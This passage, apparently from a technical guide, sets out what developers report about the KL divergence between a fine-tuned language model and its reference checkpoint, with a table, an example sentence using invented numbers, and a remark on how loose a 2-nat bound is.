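| Value | The formula, the number of prompts and responses, and a standard error grouped by prompt | An upper bound, with the reason it holds |
| Reference | The exact checkpoint, and whether it changed during training | The exact checkpoint, and evidence of how often it produces the event |
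| Prompts | One fixed set for all runs | The prompts users will send, or a bound that holds for every prompt |
| Sampling | The same settings and software in all runs | The settings and software that users will have |
| Length | The mean length and the share of responses cut off | The maximum length users will have |
| Meaning | Any change of format between runs | The event or action in question, and the probability that the bound allows |

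A developer can give most of the information needed to compare runs in one sentence, as in this example with invented numbers: "KL(π‖π_ref) is 8.2 ± 0.4 nats per response, estimated with the exact next-token formula from one response to each of 2,000 held-out prompts, sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation; responses averaged 640 tokens, and 1% were cut off." If the developer also publishes the summed log-ratio and length of every response, readers can compute either per-token average, check the spread and recalculate the standard error.

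Readers who need a guarantee should find the last row of the table the most useful. A KL of at most 2 nats sounds like a tight limit, but it allows the probability of an event to rise from one in 10,000 to as much as 28%.
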